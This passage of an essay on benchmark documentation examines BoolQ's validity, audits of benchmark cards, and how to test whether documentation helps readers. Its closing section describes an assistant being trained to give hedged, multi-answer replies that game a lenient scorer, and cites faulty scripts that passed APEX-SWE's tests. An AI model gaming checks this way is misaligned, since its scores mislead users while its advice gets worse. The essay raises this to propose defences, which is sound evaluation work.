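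Inspect Evals also uses 3,270 questions, which is the size of BoolQ's development set. The answers to that set have been public for years, and models may have seen them in training. Clark and colleagues released the test questions without answers. So people now compare models on the development questions instead of the ones the builders set aside for the final test, and the assembly row needs a new answer.

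The adaptation row needs one too. In 2019, none of the pre-trained models that Clark and colleagues tried could beat the "yes" baseline without fine-tuning. Models can now do the task from an instruction, and there are several ways to get their answers. Inspect Evals, for example, lets users change the temperature. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) instead labels the options with letters and compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each letter, so the model doesn't write anything. The firm should test written answers, because its employees will read those.

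Even if the firm fixed all this, BoolQ might not separate the candidates. Geuter and colleagues tested four open models on random samples of BoolQ, with no worked examples and before any further training:

| Model | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 88.4% |

The top two are one point apart. On all 3,270 questions, the margin of error on that lead would be about 1.3 points if the firm compared only the totals, and larger on a sample. Both scores are also in the range that a perfect reader might get. The firm could reasonably use BoolQ to reject a model that scores 75 per cent, but shouldn't use it to choose between the top two.

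### Small studies that would fill the gaps

The firm could do all of the following in a week or two, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Look at real questions.** Collect 200 questions that employees have asked about the documents, and count how many have a yes-or-no answer. If only 40 do, BoolQ has little to do with the job and the firm can stop here.
2. **Take away the passages.** Run each candidate on 500 BoolQ questions with and without the passage. If a model gets 92 per cent with the passage and 85 per cent without it, its score is mostly evidence of what it already knew.
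3. **Check the answer key.** A model that scores 92.6 per cent on 3,270 questions disagrees with the key on about 242. Two people could answer those again without seeing either the key or the model's answer. They should also answer a random sample of the other questions, because the model and the key can make the same mistake. *Are LLMs Better than Reported? (2024)* describes a similar method, in which several language models relabel a dataset and experts review the likely errors.
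4. **Add questions without an answer.** Sulem and colleagues made theirs by matching each question with a passage that shared as many of its nouns and verbs as possible but came from a different question. The firm can do this with its own documents. Someone must check the results: in a sample of 100 from the development set, 95 really had no answer, but two of the researchers judged 43 and 63 per cent of the passages to be unrelated to the question. Unrelated passages make the task too easy.
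5. **Test the models on the firm's documents.** Write 150 questions with agreed answers, run every candidate with three versions of the prompt, and compare the ranking with BoolQ's.

The fifth study is the most useful, and it makes BoolQ largely unnecessary for this purchase. If a model gets 90 per cent of the 150 questions right, the margin of error is wide, at about 4.8 points, but the questions are about the right documents. BoolQ scores also may not predict performance on those documents. Sulem and colleagues' BERT system scored 72.88 per cent on BoolQ but only 59.53 per cent on simple yes-or-no questions about events in other texts. If BoolQ and the firm's own questions do rank its candidates in the same order, the firm could use BoolQ to screen new models before testing them on its own questions.

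### Signs of a worksheet completed as a formality

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat their worksheet as a checklist despite the instructions. The result can be a form with every box filled and almost no information in it. These invented answers for BoolQ show three ways this happens:

| Formulaic answer | What is wrong with it | A more useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 3: "BoolQ measures Boolean question answering." | It defines the capability by the dataset's name | "Deciding from a short passage whether the answer to a question is yes or no, when the passage settles it" |
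| Question 19: "We average the scores because this gives an overall score." | It restates the choice | "We found no reason in the paper. Equal weights suit us only if a wrong 'yes' does as much damage as a wrong 'no'." |
| Question 8: "The original paper shows that models need the passage." | The evidence is about a different kind of system | "The original test used BERT. We repeated it with our four candidates, and accuracy without the passage was 81 to 86 per cent." |

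The third kind is the hardest to spot, because the citation is real and the source contains evidence. The reviewer has to open the source and check which systems, data and uses the evidence covers.

Descriptions in benchmark catalogues can lead to the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *BoolQ* page describes the task as sensitive to negation handling and to calibration on borderline cases, but Clark and colleagues report that negation is rare in both the questions and the passages. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. Plain accuracy can't measure it, because a "yes" with 51 per cent confidence counts the same as one with 99 per cent. Inspect Evals files BoolQ under "Reasoning", although more than a third of the questions need only paraphrase. Someone in a hurry might well copy these short summaries into the answer to Question 3.

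Reviewers should also be suspicious of a worksheet with no gaps. Clark and colleagues wrote a careful paper, yet half the rows in the table above either lack the reason or evidence the worksheet requires or have no answer at all.

### When to revise the answers

A completed worksheet describes a benchmark at one time and for one use, so each answer should have a date. The BoolQ paper was slightly out of date even before publication. Clark and colleagues warn in a footnote that the dataset has changed since they sorted the questions by type of inference.

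A new use requires the most work. The team should rewrite its answer to Question 2 and then check every later answer against it. HELM should have done this before using BoolQ to measure social bias. The engineering firm would have to change its answer to Question 4 first, because the capability BoolQ tests is only part of what the firm's employees need.

Questions 1 and 9 to 11 need new answers when people start testing a new kind of system, such as prompted models instead of fine-tuned ones, or a system that searches for its own passages. The team should also recheck any evidence that depends on what the older systems could or couldn't do, such as BERT's results without the passages.

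A scoring fault affects Questions 15 to 17. Suppose a program accepts only responses that begin with "yes" or "no", so it rejects "Based on the passage, yes". The team should fix the program, rescore the saved responses and record which published results have changed. It should handle wrong labels the same way and give the corrected set a new version number.

Scores near the ceiling are a reason to revisit Questions 13 and 19, on whether the items still provide enough evidence and what the total score now means. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that seems possible. They found that 29 of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. They call a benchmark stagnated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable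 but score well below the ceiling. Scores on a stagnated benchmark may spread out again as models improve.

They use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, since a better estimate is rarely available. For BoolQ, the check of 110 labels gives a rough estimate of the ceiling, and the strongest of the four open models already reaches it. To score much higher, say 99 per cent, a model would probably have to agree with most of the annotators' mistakes, and the team should then check whether it had memorised the answer key.

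## What the evidence shows about transparency

People who recommend benchmark documentation often say it makes benchmarks more transparent. That can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation exposes what is missing | Three case studies and several audits | Strong, though the size of the gaps is uncertain |
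| Readers find it useful | 22 interviews about benchmark documentation, with no comparison group | Moderate |
| Readers understand or choose benchmarks better | No direct study; a few studies of other kinds of documentation | Weak |
| Benchmarks become more valid | No study | None |

Evidence that people enjoy reading a benchmark's card doesn't show that they judge the benchmark correctly, or that documentation improves benchmarks, since a team can document a bad benchmark thoroughly without making it better.

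### Gaps found with the worksheet

The best evidence that the ECBD worksheet exposes gaps still comes from its first use, on BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. Liu and colleagues filled in and checked the forms themselves, using only the paper that introduced each benchmark, and found problems in every part of the design.

These findings are easy to check because the papers and completed worksheets are public. For example, if the HELM paper does explain how its builders selected up to 1,000 items per dataset, a reader can correct the finding by quoting the passage.

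It is harder to tell how much the worksheet helped. Nobody read the same three papers without it for comparison, and experts can find such faults unaided. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found similar faults in four bias datasets in 2021, three years before the worksheet came out. Blodgett and Olteanu, both members of that team, later helped to create ECBD, so the people who tested the worksheet were unusually good at this kind of criticism. They also knew what they meant by each question and discussed any unclear wording. A benchmark user filling in the worksheet alone has none of these advantages.

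The sample is small too, and SuperGLUE and HELM both reuse BoolQ's questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three benchmarks don't represent the full range of designs. For example, none of them creates new items over time.

Other studies using different forms, such as Nayeem and Rafiei's audit of 16 resources and Bean, Kearns and colleagues' review of 445 papers, have also found many gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found similar results for datasets rather than benchmarks. It checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four websites and found that information on how to use the data was the most common kind. This roughly matches Liu and colleagues' observation that builders describe their choices more often than they justify them.

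A form exposes gaps more reliably with some questions than with others. Nayeem and Rafiei's two annotators almost always agreed on whether documentation mentioned a given item. But Bean, Kearns and colleagues' reviewers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper defined what it measured.

Some gaps in a benchmark's coverage don't appear on a documentation form. Diddee and colleagues point out that BIG-bench's questions on Hindu knowledge cover the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of spiritual texts. A card could accurately describe the test as "questions about Hinduism", and a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission without looking at the items.

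### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues looked for gaps on a much larger scale. Their website, Evaluation Cards, combines benchmark cards written by Auto-BenchmarkCard, test results from a community repository, and model information from public catalogues. In June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

To rerun a test, another team needs at least its most basic settings. For an ordinary test, these are the temperature and the maximum answer length. For an agent, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric checked, 96.5 per cent had records that lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6 per cent and the temperature from 93.9 per cent.

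This is a low standard because it doesn't include the random seed or the hardware, so some of the remaining 3.5 per cent may be impossible to repeat exactly.

Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the model's developer and an outside organisation had reported results. None of the developers' records gave the temperature or the maximum length, while the outside organisations' records gave 16.6 per cent of the settings on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report their own tests less fully. That may be true, but outside organisations' results often come from evaluation software that can log settings automatically. A developer may also have published the temperature in a technical report without it reaching the repository.

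Missing records are less likely to explain the disagreements between organisations, because the corpus contains both scores. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same model's score on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the scale. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, three sources give the model QwQ-32B scores of 76.4, 70.4 and 12.0. Someone who looked at only one leaderboard would not see these differences.

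A few of these disagreements may be errors in matching names. The website lists two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9 and 61.8 per cent, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 benchmark names by hand and found that their software had matched 77.4 per cent correctly.

### What the 10.7 per cent measures

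In Reuel and colleagues' audit, the median benchmark's documentation is only 10.7 per cent complete, equivalent to 3 fields out of 28. They calculate completeness as the average over all 28 fields, with partial credit for fields that have several parts. They conclude that benchmark documentation is "thin".

However, only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card from Auto-BenchmarkCard, and the cards supply most of the fields. The median almost certainly falls among the two-thirds of benchmarks without a card, so it would be the same even if the cards were twice as detailed.

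The website's page for GPT-5, which has results on 118 benchmarks, gives an idea of how much difference a card makes. The 64 benchmarks with a card are 93 per cent complete, and the rest are 11 per cent complete. Two of the 28 fields, for a preregistration link and for whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, are empty throughout the corpus, so the benchmarks with a card are close to the highest possible score of 26 fields out of 28.

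If the same pattern holds for all 635 benchmarks, the mean is about 38 per cent, far above the median. If Reuel and colleagues added cards for another 110 benchmarks, more than half would have one, and the median would jump into the range of the benchmarks with cards, even though builders had written no new documentation.

The 10.7 per cent therefore mostly measures how many benchmarks have a card in this corpus. A benchmark with a detailed 40-page paper may lack a card because nobody has run it through Auto-BenchmarkCard, or because the software failed to match its name. In their guide to the website, Reuel and colleagues treat every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is unfair to builders who disclosed the detail somewhere the website doesn't cover.

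The 93 per cent could instead overstate how informative the documentation is, because a field counts as complete if it has any entry. For example, the validation entry for RealToxicityPrompts would count in full, although it only repeats the name of the scoring tool.

The audit is good evidence that scores usually circulate without the information people need to interpret them, but poor evidence of how much documentation exists. To estimate that, two people could take a random 50 of the 424 benchmarks without cards and search their papers, websites and code for the 28 fields. If they typically found 20 fields, the information would just be scattered, and automatically generated cards could gather it easily. If they typically found five, the benchmark builders would have to write the rest.

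### What readers liked and asked for

Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who had evaluated models: six doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical sales engineer. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The participants first described how they look for benchmarks and what makes this difficult, then reviewed an example card and suggested improvements.

They liked the short entries and the fixed structure, and often said the sections on methodology, validation and risks were helpful. One valued the list of similar benchmarks most. Another wanted to know who had labelled the data, and would not trust people without a background in chemistry to label a chemistry dataset.

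More than half of the interviewees asked for examples of the data and for explicit comparisons with similar benchmarks. These requests are probably more informative than the praise, because people tend to be polite about something their interviewer has made but have little reason to invent a need for example items. Builders can easily include a few typical items and a difficult one in their answer to Question 6 of the ECBD worksheet.

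One interviewee said the overview and the description of the data would be enough to decide whether a benchmark was useful. This is favorable to the card's format, but it is also concerning, because someone who read only those parts could miss the limitations, which are in a different section.

Interviews by Sokol and colleagues show that ten people expected BenchmarkCards to help them. Sokol and colleagues claim that their studies "confirm that BenchmarkCards improve the clarity and comparability of LLM benchmarks", but the interviews can't confirm that because nobody had to choose a benchmark and no comparison group worked from the original papers.

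Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people from nine organisations between February and April 2026, although their abstract mentions only ten. The interviewees included engineers, evaluators and people who work on policy. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a result. The policy interviewees had little time for technical details. They wanted clear conclusions and wanted to know who had reported each score. The website therefore has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language summary.

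The feedback on the website was mostly positive, and one interviewee called the time it saves "huge". But Reuel and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own networks and admit that they may have missed critical views. They plan a systematic study of usability.

In surveys, the benchmark authors who checked Sokol and colleagues' cards and the researchers asked about HOW2BENCH gave similarly favourable opinions. It is less certain that people would read the documentation at work. In *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts datasheets to health data, every interviewee said they would use a healthsheet if a dataset came with one. But an interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read all the information on a standard model card "when they're actually on the job". A website such as Evaluation Cards could help answer this question by recording which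 sections people open before they choose a benchmark.

### Do readers understand benchmarks better?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment or field study on whether benchmark documentation helps people understand or choose benchmarks. Liu and colleagues left user studies of ECBD to future work. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of documents, and most of those studies are several years old.

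*Impact Assessment Card* (2025), the most recent study, compares a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each used one of the documents for a task that involved writing an email. In all three groups, people were faster with the card and wrote better emails. Using the card, compliance experts scored an average of 3.59 out of 5 for their emails, developers 3.53 and the public 2.92. On a standard usability questionnaire, developers gave the card 67 out of 100 and the report 59.

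This is encouraging for benchmark cards, which also condense longer documents. It is less relevant to the worksheet, which adds reasons and evidence that the paper may not contain. Writing a good email about an AI system's risks is also quite different from judging whether a score supports a claim.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to work out the details.

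Boyd's study is the closest to a test of the worksheet, because it measured what people noticed and not just what they liked. *Right the docs* (2023) goes a little too far in describing it as linking datasheets directly to "improved practice", since people who notice a problem in a study may not fix it at work. A datasheet may also draw attention to ethics simply by including questions about consent and privacy. The worksheet could do the same for validity, but this would need testing.

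The only field experiment is on model cards. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a researcher at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The study compared the change in these models' weekly downloads with the change for similar models that didn't get a new card. The paper recommends larger samples for a firmer conclusion. The follow-up period for the first batch also included the Thanksgiving holiday season, when people may download fewer models regardless of the documentation.

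Even a clear effect on downloads would be hard to interpret. A hospital that learns from a model card that a model is bad at medical questions should not download it, so good documentation can make a product less popular. The number of people using a form is also weak evidence of its effects. Gebru and colleagues concluded that datasheets had "already begun to increase transparency and accountability" because researchers had adopted them and companies were running pilots, but this shows only that people were willing to try them.

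Readers' opinions of a document may not show how well they understood it. *Paper Plain* (2022) presents a tool that helps people without medical training read medical research papers, partly through short summaries in plain language. In an experiment, the tool improved their reading experience, but they answered an average of 3.67 out of 7 comprehension questions correctly with it and 3.50 with an ordinary PDF. The similar scores are unsurprising because the answers were in the papers and not in the summaries. Likewise, a benchmark card without a field for reasons probably won't help anyone understand why the builders chose a metric.

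### Do the benchmarks themselves improve?

There is no direct evidence that documentation makes benchmarks more valid. It could do so in two ways.

Benchmark builders can more easily make a smaller claim, which they may be able to support with the evidence they already have. This helps only if readers notice that the claim is smaller, which depends on whether documentation improves their understanding.

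Documentation may also help developers build a better test by helping them notice gaps in the items early enough to fill them, though this is harder to achieve. Exam developers' experience with evidence-centered design gives some reason to expect this benefit. Comparing well-documented benchmarks with poorly documented ones would not prove it, because teams that document their work carefully probably also check their items carefully. Their benchmarks might be better even if the documentation had no effect.

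A fair test of the worksheet would give 40 teams the same brief, such as designing a benchmark for assistants that answer questions about staff handbooks, and randomly assign half the teams to use it. Each team would submit a plan and 50 items after a week. Experts who didn't know which teams had used the worksheet would then judge how well the items covered the capability and whether the scoring rules would work. Finished benchmarks would be more convincing evidence, because researchers could check how well the scores predict performance in real use, but few organisations would pay for 40 of them.

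### A trial with readers

Testing whether the worksheet helps readers would take far fewer resources. Researchers could recruit people who choose or review benchmarks and give each a benchmark's paper and a claim about its scores. A randomly selected half would also get a completed worksheet. Everyone would then decide whether the benchmark supports the claim.

BoolQ scores support the claim that a model scoring 92 per cent is better than one scoring 75 per cent at answering yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia passages. They don't support the claim that the higher-scoring model can tell when a contract doesn't settle a question, because every question in BoolQ has a yes or no answer.

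The benchmark should support about half of the claims. A worksheet with many gaps could make people suspicious of every claim, and if most of the claims were unsupported, this suspicion could be mistaken for understanding. Independent experts should agree on the correct answers beforehand, using the items, the scoring code and any validity studies, but not the worksheets. If the experts used the worksheets too, the trial might only measure how well people can copy answers from them.

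A trial with a few hundred readers could be enough. Suppose half of the readers with only the paper answer correctly, which is no better than chance, and the worksheet raises this to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial would need about 170 readers per group. That makes 340 in total, not many more than the 235 in *Impact Assessment Card*. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take about 390 per group.

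These numbers assume that each reader judges one claim. Readers could judge several, but the researchers would then have to account for some readers being better at this than others. The trial should also cover at least 20 benchmarks, so that one exceptionally clear worksheet can't determine the result. The benchmarks' builders should write the worksheets, because the people who invented the form will rarely write the ones that readers use.

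A third group could get the paper and an ordinary summary of the same length as the worksheet. If this group did just as well, the benefit would come from having a shorter text to read, and builders could skip answering the 20 questions.

All the groups should be allowed to use a language model, since many of their members would use one at work. The worksheet might offer little advantage on questions about the metric or the number of items, because a model can quickly find those in a paper. The worksheet should help most where the builders have recorded a reason or a test result that isn't in the paper.

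### Can documentation make a weak benchmark look good?

A completed form looks professional, and readers may trust a benchmark more because of it. Reuel and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for the possibility that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, when it only measures how much of the documentation is there. To discourage this, they explain the difference between completeness and quality, and don't give letter grades or set a pass mark, but they accept that they can't fully prevent it.

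Their website still displays completeness as a percentage, and a company could advertise its benchmark as "93 per cent complete". A language model can fill in enough fields to reach that score even if nobody has tested whether the benchmark works.

The best reply to this objection is that a good form also makes weaknesses easier to see, such as an admission under Question 17 that nobody has tested the metric. But only readers who get that far will see it, so builders could put the most serious weakness at the top, next to the intended use. Evaluation Cards already does something similar in its summary view, which gives each benchmark's main caveat alongside what it measures and who it is for.

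Nobody has measured how often documentation creates false confidence, but the trial could test this by giving another group of readers worksheets full of formulaic answers, such as "we use accuracy because it is the standard metric". If these readers accepted more unsupported claims than people who had only read the paper, the objection would be right, at least for badly completed forms. Conferences would then have good reason not to require worksheets unless reviewers had time to read them properly.

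### Can documentation help people cheat?

Sokol and colleagues raise the concern that people could use a detailed list of a benchmark's limitations to game it. Suppose the staff-handbook team discloses that its scoring program accepts any answer containing the right fact. A developer could then train an assistant to reply that employees can carry over "five days, or possibly eight, or none". That answer would earn full marks whenever one of the three was right, so the assistant's score would rise even though its advice had got worse.

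Sokol and colleagues propose alerting a benchmark's owners when someone changes its card and reviewing the changes. This would protect the card against tampering, but it wouldn't stop anyone from exploiting a limitation that the card describes accurately.

A stronger reply is that secrecy often gives little protection. If the items and scoring code are public, a developer with a lot to gain can find the weakness without a worksheet. Hua, Na and colleagues did this with APEX-SWE by writing faulty scripts that passed all of its tests. Secrecy hurts ordinary users most, because they won't inspect the code and will take the score at face value.

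Most of the worksheet doesn't help developers cheat. A developer can't raise a score by learning that the benchmark is for HR departments or that its builders interviewed 12 managers to choose the weights. The risk comes mainly from the answers about scoring and any test items the builders quote as examples.

Builders can handle those answers the way software companies often handle security flaws, by fixing the problem before publishing the details. The handbook team could change its program to reject answers that list several possibilities, rescore the saved responses, and then describe the fault and the correction. If it couldn't fix the fault quickly, it could warn readers that the program sometimes accepts contradictory answers, without explaining how to produce them. It could also keep 200 questions private and have people mark the answers. If an assistant did much better on the public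 questions than on the private ones, the team would have reason to investigate.
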